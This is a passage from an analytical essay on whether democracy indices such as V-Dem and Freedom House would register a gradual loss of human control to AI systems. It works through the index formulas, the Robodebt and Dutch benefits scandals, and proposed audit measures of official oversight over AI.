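Voters without jobs already have power. In Britain's 2017 election, a plan to make people use their property wealth to pay for social care helped lose Theresa May her majority, according to The Political Quarterly, which cautions that retired people do not all want the same things. In 2026 the political scientist Ben Ansell suggested that the richest pensioners who still work should pay slightly more tax, and received a public rebuke from a senior politician, hostile newspaper columns and angry letters. His much larger proposals for a tax system that could survive AI attracted no such attention,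 he notes in *Who pays tax after the AI revolution?* (Ansell, 2026).

Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in a state that still depends on workers, many of whom are their children or expect to be pensioners themselves. But unemployed people live in the same state and have far less political success. The difference probably has more to do with numbers, turnout and public sympathy than with work. If AI put most adults out of work, the unemployed would be a majority of voters, and a party that ignored them would lose elections. The argument for gradual disempowerment therefore needs an account of how leaders would escape accountability to voters. Most plausibly, leaders would stop honouring elections because it had become safe to do so, or AI companies would use their wealth to influence what voters believe and which candidates can afford to run.

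A related objection is that people can use the power they have now to protect themselves. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the remedies for this kind of disempowerment are political, because people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The local votes against data centres in November 2026 show that American voters can at least slow AI's physical growth, but they did so while governments still needed them. The objection best supports acting early, since laws on taxing AI profits or on who controls automated police are easier to pass before anyone can safely ignore the public.

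Others expect the owners of AI to keep control of it, in which case citizens could protect themselves by owning shares or a public fund. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who doubts that ownership is enough during rapid change. The essay's example is England's landed aristocrats, who began the Industrial Revolution rich and powerful but lost their power to entrepreneurs. The comparison supports only part of Millidge's case, because the aristocrats lost power to other people, and they lost it slowly enough that the House of Lords could veto most laws until 1911.

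### Predictions that people can check

The easiest prediction to check is that governments will get a smaller share of their revenue from people's work. So far the trend has gone the other way. OECD (2025) reports that between 2023 and 2024, social contributions rose as a share of GDP in 26 of 36 OECD countries and personal income tax revenue rose in 28, as governments raised effective tax rates on labour. Profits may start to catch up. Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world’s fiscal crunch* (2026) reports that American companies' pre-tax earnings grew by $1.2 trillion, or 30 per cent, in a year. Higher profits don't show that workers are earning less, so the figures to watch are workers' share of national income and the taxes on their pay.

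A fall in those taxes would confirm only the first step of the argument. The next is that governments will care less about people they do not need. If so, spending on educating and training people for work that AI can do should fall by more than declining pupil numbers or tight budgets explain. Researchers could test this by comparing regions or professions that AI has affected to different degrees. They could also check whether policy still follows public opinion, and whether it does so less in countries where revenue from labour has fallen most.

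Parliaments could directly track how much governments still need human cooperation by requiring police forces, tax offices and benefits agencies to report each year how many penalties they imposed without involving an official who could have refused. A rising number would not prove abuse, since many of these penalties would be correct parking fines. For more serious penalties, such as frozen bank accounts, detentions and bans on public meetings, parliaments could require the involvement of an official who can refuse, while they still have the power to enforce that rule.

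## What democracy indices would and would not register

Until parliaments collect figures like these, people who want to know how a democracy is doing will probably look up its score on a democracy index. The most detailed scores come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg. Its measure of electoral democracy follows Dahl's list of institutions. A country can keep these institutions while it loses control of its decisions. How much control it could lose without its score changing depends on what V-Dem asks its experts and how it combines their answers.

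### How V-Dem scores a country

V-Dem's own staff look up plain facts, such as whether voters elect the upper house. For anything that needs judgement, it sends questionnaires to experts, most of them academics. V-Dem seeks at least five experts for each question in each country and year, and at least three of the five should be citizens or permanent residents of the country (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, *Methodology*, 2026). It keeps the experts' names secret and turns away people with close ties to a party or senior officials.

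A typical question is whether public officials are "rigorous and impartial in the performance of their duties". According to Our World in Data's *Rigorous and impartial public administration* (2026), experts answer on a scale from 0, where arbitrary or biased administration is rampant, to 4, where it is very limited.

Some experts mark more strictly than others, so V-Dem uses a statistical model to estimate how strict and how reliable each expert is, rather than simply averaging their answers. If one expert gives a 3 wherever a colleague gives a 4, the model can treat the two answers as the same opinion. Some experts also rate a second country, or invented countries that V-Dem describes to them, which helps the model put different countries on one scale.

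V-Dem's model produces a best estimate and an interval with an estimated 68 per cent chance of containing the true value. The interval widens when experts disagree or few of them answer. V-Dem's codebook strongly advises against using scores based on three or fewer experts.

Experts answer V-Dem's questions about the conduct of elections only for years in which the country holds a national election. V-Dem carries those answers forward until the next one.

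### The two main formulas

The Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) has five components, each between 0 and 1: elected officials (*O*), clean elections (*C*), freedom of association (*A*), suffrage (*S*), and freedom of expression with alternative sources of information (*X*). Half of the index is their product and half is a weighted average:

EDI = ½(*O* × *C* × *A* × *S* × *X*) + ½(*O*/8 + *C*/4 + *A*/4 + *S*/8 + *X*/4)

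Strength in one component can make up for weakness in another in the average but not in the product. A country with 0.9 on all five has an average of 0.9 but a product of only 0.59, so its EDI is about 0.75. Elected officials and suffrage have half the weight of the other components in the average because, as Coppedge and colleagues acknowledge, a country can score well on them by meeting formal requirements.

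The Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) adds a liberal component, *L*, which covers the rule of law, civil liberties, and the power of courts and the legislature to restrain the executive. If *Q* is the EDI raised to the power 1.585, then

LDI = 0.25*Q* + 0.25*L* + 0.5*QL*

V-Dem chose the exponent 1.585 so that a country with an EDI of 0.5 and a perfect *L* would have an LDI of 0.5. With *L* = 1, the formula gives 0.25 + 0.75*Q* = 0.5, so *Q*, the EDI raised to that exponent, must be one third, and 0.5 to the power 1.585 is one third.

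For 2025, V-Dem gives the United States an EDI of 0.74 and an LDI of 0.57, with an interval of 0.51 to 0.62 for the LDI. *Q* is then about 0.62, and solving the formula for *L* gives about 0.74. Any change in *L* changes the LDI by 0.25 + 0.5*Q*, or about 0.56, times as much. If *L*, which covers courts, legislature and civil liberties, fell by 0.1, a tenth of its scale, the LDI would fall by 0.056 to about 0.51, the bottom of the interval. A reader comparing the two LDI scores could not be confident that anything had changed.

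### Questions closest to each criterion

Three other organisations publish well-known scores. Analysts at Freedom House, an American organisation, give each country 0 to 4 points on each of 25 questions, for a total of up to 100. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research company, uses 60 questions and takes some of the answers from opinion polls. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation in Stockholm, builds separate scores for representation, rights, the rule of law and participation, and does not combine them into one overall score (Tufis and Hudson, 2026, *The Global State of Democracy Indices Codebook*).

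The table paraphrases the questions closest to each of Dahl's criteria and to the correction of wrong decisions. For International IDEA, it gives score names instead.

| Condition | V-Dem | Freedom House | EIU | International IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective participation | Do policymakers consult civil society groups? | Is the government open and transparent? | Do authorities promote political participation? | Civil society, civic engagement |
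| Voting equality | Was the election free and fair? Does power depend on wealth or social group? | Were elections free and fair? | Are elections free and fair? | Credible elections, political equality |
| Enlightened understanding | Do the media offer a range of views? Does the government censor them? | Are the media free and independent? | Is there free discussion with diverse opinions? | Freedom of expression, freedom of the press |
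| Control of the agenda | How do leaders and legislators gain office? | Do elected representatives determine policy? | Do elected representatives determine policy? | Elected government, effective parliament |
| Inclusion | What share of adult citizens may vote? Is the voter register accurate? | Do all groups have full political rights? | Do all adults have the vote? | Inclusive suffrage |
| Correction of wrong decisions | Are officials impartial? Do people have access to justice? | Does due process prevail in civil and criminal matters? | Can citizens petition for redress? | Access to justice, predictable enforcement |

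The four columns are less independent than they look because International IDEA takes many of its underlying figures from V-Dem. If V-Dem's experts overlook a change, International IDEA's scores will mostly miss it too.

Several of these questions concern formal rights and procedures. V-Dem's suffrage figure is the share of adult citizens with a legal right to vote, so it stays at 100 per cent even if faulty software removes thousands of eligible people from the register. The experts' question about the register could reflect those removals, but only for an election year. V-Dem's component for elected officials records who chooses the head of government, who appoints the cabinet and whether voters elect the legislators, so a country would still receive full marks if its ministers signed everything an AI system drafted.

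Other questions concern abuse by people. V-Dem asks how likely a legislature or an ombudsman is to investigate officials who act illegally or unethically. If a supplier's update makes a benefits model stricter, no official has acted illegally or unethically. V-Dem's questions about the media cover government censorship and the range of views in newspapers and broadcasts, but not whether most voters get their information through one company's chatbot. V-Dem runs a separate survey about the internet and social media, but the answers to that survey do not enter the EDI.

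Delegation to AI could even raise some scores. On impartial administration, V-Dem asks experts to consider whether officials obey the law and "treat like cases alike", and it lists nepotism, cronyism and discrimination as examples of bias. Software has no relatives or friends to favor. Australia's Robodebt scheme treated like cases alike but broke the law every time, so an expert could defend either a high or a low score. The EIU asks whether the civil service is willing and able to carry out government policy. A ministry of obedient AI agents would score very well, although it would also carry out a policy that human officials might refuse.

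V-Dem has a question about how the state funds itself, but it puts taxes on income and taxes on company profits in the same category. Kulveit and colleagues worry that governments will stop depending on their people's wages, and this could happen without changing the answer to that question.

Scores on some existing questions would change, and these questions need no new wording to cover AI. V-Dem asks whether legislators have staff with policy expertise, and a parliament that replaced these staff with software should lose points. Freedom House asks whether elected representatives determine policy, which comes closer to measuring control of the agenda than any other question in the indices. It also asks whether forces "external to the political sphere" dominate people's political choices, and these could include an AI company. However, analysts would need evidence that ministers had stopped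 making decisions, and ministers who sign every rule still appear to be making them.

V-Dem's list of seven principles of democracy includes a majoritarian one, that a majority must be able to carry out its will as policy. Loss of control to AI systems would violate that principle, but V-Dem has no full index for it. Coppedge and colleagues say this is because they could not find a "coherent and defensible" way to measure it.

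### How a real change disappears in the total

Even if experts noticed a change and lowered their ratings, the total might hardly move. The liberal component, *L*, averages three parts, one of which covers equality before the law and individual liberty. That part combines 14 questions on matters from torture to property rights, one of them about impartial administration. If all 14 counted equally, which is only roughly true, that question would make up 1/42 of *L*.

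If every expert lowered the United States' score on that question by a full step, a quarter of its scale, *L* would fall by 0.25/42, or 0.006. The LDI would fall by about 0.003, a thirtieth of the width of the interval. If experts also lowered the country's scores by a full step on the questions about predictable laws and about men's and women's access to justice, the LDI would fall by about 0.013, still only an eighth of the interval.

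This is reasonable for an index that has to distinguish Denmark from North Korea. But someone who wants to know about administration needs the scores for individual questions, which V-Dem publishes, rather than the total.

### The American decline of 2025

Democracy indices register some losses quickly. Between 2024 and 2025, the United States fell from 0.75 to 0.57 on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) and from 20th to 51st in its ranking. V-Dem's steering committee reports that only 36 of 25,464 yearly scores since 1789 reflect a larger one-year fall. The largest was in the Netherlands in 1940, when Germany invaded.

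The EDI fell too, from 0.84 to 0.74. The published scores imply that *L* fell from about 0.89 to 0.74. Either change alone would have brought the LDI down to about 0.65, so each accounts for roughly half of the LDI's fall.

Experts changed their answers most on questions about events that people could watch. They gave lower ratings on whether Congress and other bodies would investigate the executive, on government efforts to censor the media, and on academic and cultural freedom. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe a "rapid and aggressive concentration of powers in the presidency" and calculate that the score for legislative constraints fell by a third in a year.

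They add that the electoral components remain stable for now. This is weak reassurance, because experts last rated an American national election in 2024 and V-Dem carried those answers forward. The November 2026 midterms, which V-Dem called a critical test in advance, give the experts a new election to rate. Our World in Data expects the next scores in March 2027.

A president could leave inspectors, reporters and universities alone but have one AI system draft every federal rule, with a staff too small to change the drafts. Congress could still hold hearings and courts could still strike rules down, so V-Dem's experts would have little reason to lower any of the ratings that fell in 2025. That year, the Department of Government Efficiency did use AI to pick rules for repeal, but V-Dem has no question that would separate this from the rest of the president's conduct.

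### Two welfare scandals as a test

The Dutch and Australian welfare scandals are a fairer test than an imagined president, because inquiries have established what went wrong and when. If the indices can register a loss of control inside the administration, both countries' scores should have fallen, preferably before the inquiries reported.

Freedom House's *Netherlands* report for 2020 describes the childcare benefits affair, including illegal practices going back to 2012 and the official findings against the tax office. It still keeps the country at 4 out of 4 for openness and transparency. The Netherlands lost a point that year for the treatment of migrant workers instead.

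A year later, after the cabinet had resigned, Freedom House lowered the score for openness from 4 to 3, and the total fell from 98 to 97. It explained that the tax agency had "systematically violated laws and regulations" for years, falsely accused people of fraud and withheld information. Freedom House kept full marks for an independent judiciary, for due process, and for whether elected representatives determine policy. The due-process score may have stayed the same partly because the question covers "civil and criminal matters", and a benefit decision is neither in the usual sense.

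Four years of unlawful debts under Robodebt had no visible effect on Australia's scores. Freedom House's *Australia* for 2019, the year the government stopped relying on income averaging, gives full marks for openness, the judiciary, due process and elected control of policy, and does not mention Robodebt in its comments on these questions. The country did lose a point for press freedom that year, largely because police had raided journalists, including at a broadcaster, in June.

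Australia again received full marks on all four questions for 2021. The royal commission published its report in 2023, but Freedom House's chapter for that year does not mention Robodebt. Australia's score for openness was by then 3 out of 4, and the text under that question discusses a former prime minister who had secretly appointed himself to five extra ministries. The chapter does mention the tribunal that had repeatedly rejected income averaging, but only because earlier governments had filled it with political allies.

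A drop of one point, or none, could be defended as about right, because both countries kept free elections and independent courts, and both eventually stopped the practice. The scale also has to cover the world's worst dictatorships, so one agency's conduct can account for only a few points. The timing is harder to defend, because the only reduction came nine years after the practices began and a year after parliament exposed them.

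Other assessments gave no better warning. Sustainable Governance Indicators' *Executive Accountability*, which compares Australia's score with its 2014 score, says that the country's audit and ombudsman offices "act capably and independently". The royal commission later strongly criticised the Ombudsman's office for its part in Robodebt. In the Netherlands, the World Bank's score for government effectiveness fell from 2.03 in 2018 to 1.75 in 2024, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The sharpest drop came between 2020 and 2021, when the scandal brought down the cabinet, but Statistics Netherlands' *SDG 16.2 Institutions* suggests that the pandemic may explain it, and the score does not separate the effects of the two.

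Written assessments recorded far more than the scores did, but also after the fact. In 2021 the speaker of the Dutch parliament asked the Venice Commission (2021), which advises European states on constitutional law, why "power and countervailing power worked insufficiently". V-Dem's liberal component is meant to measure much the same checks on power. The Bertelsmann Stiftung (2022), a German foundation, wrote that all three branches of government were complicit. The European Commission (2023) was still following up on the affair by name in its yearly rule-of-law review, which gives no scores. International IDEA's country profile mentions the tax office's discriminatory algorithms but wrongly says the scandal brought down a government in 2023.

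V-Dem's question on impartial administration would be a finer test, and anyone can run it. V-Dem's *Download the data* (2026) offers the scores for every year and, for 273 indicators, each anonymous expert's ratings. A researcher would need old editions of the data as well as the current one, because V-Dem recalculates all past years with each release, so the current score for 2016 may reflect what experts learned in 2023. If the score for 2016 was high when V-Dem first published it and is lower now, the index registered the scandal only in retrospect.

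### The dispute over expert judgement

Political scientists were already arguing about whether expert scores can be trusted. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng instead used facts that anyone can count, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, whether leaders evade term limits and how many journalists are in prison. These measures showed little evidence that the world had become less democratic over the previous decade, although expert scores had fallen. The scores may have fallen because experts had grown more pessimistic, perhaps from repeatedly reading about democracy in crisis.

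Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers replied to Little and Meng in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that countable facts cover only part of democracy, and that V-Dem's data give little support to the idea that its coders have grown more pessimistic. Michael Miller argued in *How Little and Meng's Objective Approach Fails in Democracies* (2024) that their measures work especially badly in countries that are still democratic. For instance, a democracy whose government bullies broadcasters but loses the next election looks healthy if we count only turnover.

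If Little and Meng are right that pessimism can bias expert ratings, alarming news about AI could lead experts to mark a country down even though its ministers control their software well. But the facts that Little and Meng count, such as election losses by ruling parties, would not show a real loss of control, because the winners can inherit the same AI systems and be unable to change them.

Experts probably score countries too high on delegation to AI, at least until a scandal breaks. They are unlikely to lower a score for problems they haven't read about, and most delegation happens inside agencies, where neither journalists nor professors see it. Experts on courts or parties may know nothing about a benefits office's software. They can also fall back on a country's reputation. In 2016, an expert with no information about Dutch administration would have had every reason to give it a 4.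 The Freedom House scores fit this pattern, though two countries are too few to establish it.

After a scandal, the bias could reverse. Experts who have just read a damning inquiry may lower a country's score in the year the problem ended, and a government that investigates itself honestly would then score lower than one that never investigates. Researchers could measure both effects by giving experts descriptions of invented countries. Half would read about officials who approve whatever a senior colleague recommends, and half about officials who approve whatever a model recommends, with the same share of errors in both descriptions. Any difference in the ratings would come from the experts' attitudes to AI.

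### Experts who ask a chatbot

Experts may increasingly use AI themselves to answer V-Dem's questionnaires, which are long and cover many details that nobody remembers. This could make the scores more accurate. In 2017, an expert on Australian administration might have learned from a model that had read every audit report in the country that a tribunal kept rejecting the same kind of debt.

Experts' use of chatbots could also damage V-Dem's method, which relies on their errors being independent. Suppose each of five experts has a typical error of one point. If their errors are independent, the average of the five has a typical error of 0.45 points (1/√5). If three of them take their answer from the same chatbot and so share its error, the figure rises to 0.66 (√11/5), almost half as large again. V-Dem's model would not detect the shared source. It might treat the three experts' agreement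 as a sign of unusual reliability and give them more weight. The published interval would then narrow even though the score had become less certain.

A chatbot asked about Dutch democracy would also draw heavily on what people have already written about it, including V-Dem's own past scores. Experts who relied on the chatbot would tend to repeat last year's answer, which would make the scores even slower to register a gradual change.

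V-Dem could ask experts whether they used AI and for which questions. Outsiders can look for signs of AI use in the published ratings. If disagreement among experts on the same country shrinks steadily from 2023 onwards, and shrinks most on obscure questions, the experts may be consulting the same source. Better training or clearer questions could also reduce disagreement, so V-Dem would still need to ask.

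### Measures that could be added

Democracy indices could remedy this by collecting facts about control over AI systems. Four of the tests from earlier sections produce numbers they could use.

| Measure | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI drafts that officials change in substance | First drafts and final rules in agency archives | Agencies may delete the drafts or make changes for show |
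| Share of planted errors that officials catch | Tests by a national audit office | Some countries may plant easier errors than others |
| Share of appeals that succeed | Tribunal records | Depends on who manages to appeal |
| Time from the start of an error to its correction | Court files, audits and inquiries | Leaves out errors that nobody has found |

An archive of drafts costs almost nothing to keep, but the US Transportation Department's policy of deleting AI output after seven days shows how easily drafts can be lost. An index would still rely on expert judgement to decide which changes are substantial, but the experts would at least be judging two documents that others can read rather than a whole country.

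To compare countries by how many planted errors their officials catch, audit offices would have to agree on how hard the errors should be to find. They could gauge difficulty by having experienced staff look for the same errors with plenty of time and no AI recommendation. If those staff find 90 per cent and officials working through the normal queue find 15 per cent, the gap suggests that the low rate reflects weak oversight rather than errors that were too hard to find.

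Tribunals in many countries publish the share of appeals that succeed, but this figure can mislead. Suppose two countries each refuse 10,000 valid claims. In the first, 1,000 people appeal and 600 win. The second makes appeals so difficult that only the 100 people with the clearest cases try, and 90 of them win. The second country has the higher success rate, 90 per cent against 60, but it has corrected only 90 wrong decisions, compared with 600 in the first. An index should instead use the share of all wrong decisions that appeals correct, estimated from a random sample of refusals as described earlier.

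Average time to correction can mislead in a similar way. If a government finds ten errors that each lasted a year, its average is one year. If its auditors then discover an eleventh that has lasted eight years, the average rises to about 1.6 years, so finding the error makes the government look worse. Robodebt would have been missing from the average for as long as it ran. Publishing the number of errors found beside the average, and having the audit office choose at random which systems to examine, could reduce this problem.

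Ranking countries by these four measures would create an incentive to manipulate them. The measures would also miss parts of the problem, such as voters relying on a single chatbot, or a supplier's default settings replacing a choice the council should have made.

If a few questions about control over delegated decisions were added to an existing index, their effect would be lost in the total, as that of impartial administration is. V-Dem could instead create a component for such control and combine it with the EDI by the formula it already uses for the LDI. With the American EDI of 0.74, a fall in that component from 0.9 to 0.5 would lower the resulting index by about 0.22, twice the width of the interval around the American LDI.

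V-Dem's main scores go back to 1789, but an index that included a question about AI systems would cover fewer years, because the question has no answer for a year like 1950. V-Dem has accepted such gaps before. It publishes no participatory or deliberative index for the years before 1900 because some of the questions made no sense for that period.

The larger obstacle is that hardly any government collects data on how often its officials catch AI errors. If an index relied on governments to volunteer this data, the most open countries would get lower scores because they would be the first to test their officials and publish embarrassing results. V-Dem could start with the factual question of how many of a government's high-risk AI systems have a published error rate and a published share of errors that officials catch. Its staff can answer this from public documents. A country that publishes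 neither figure would score zero, regardless of its reputation.
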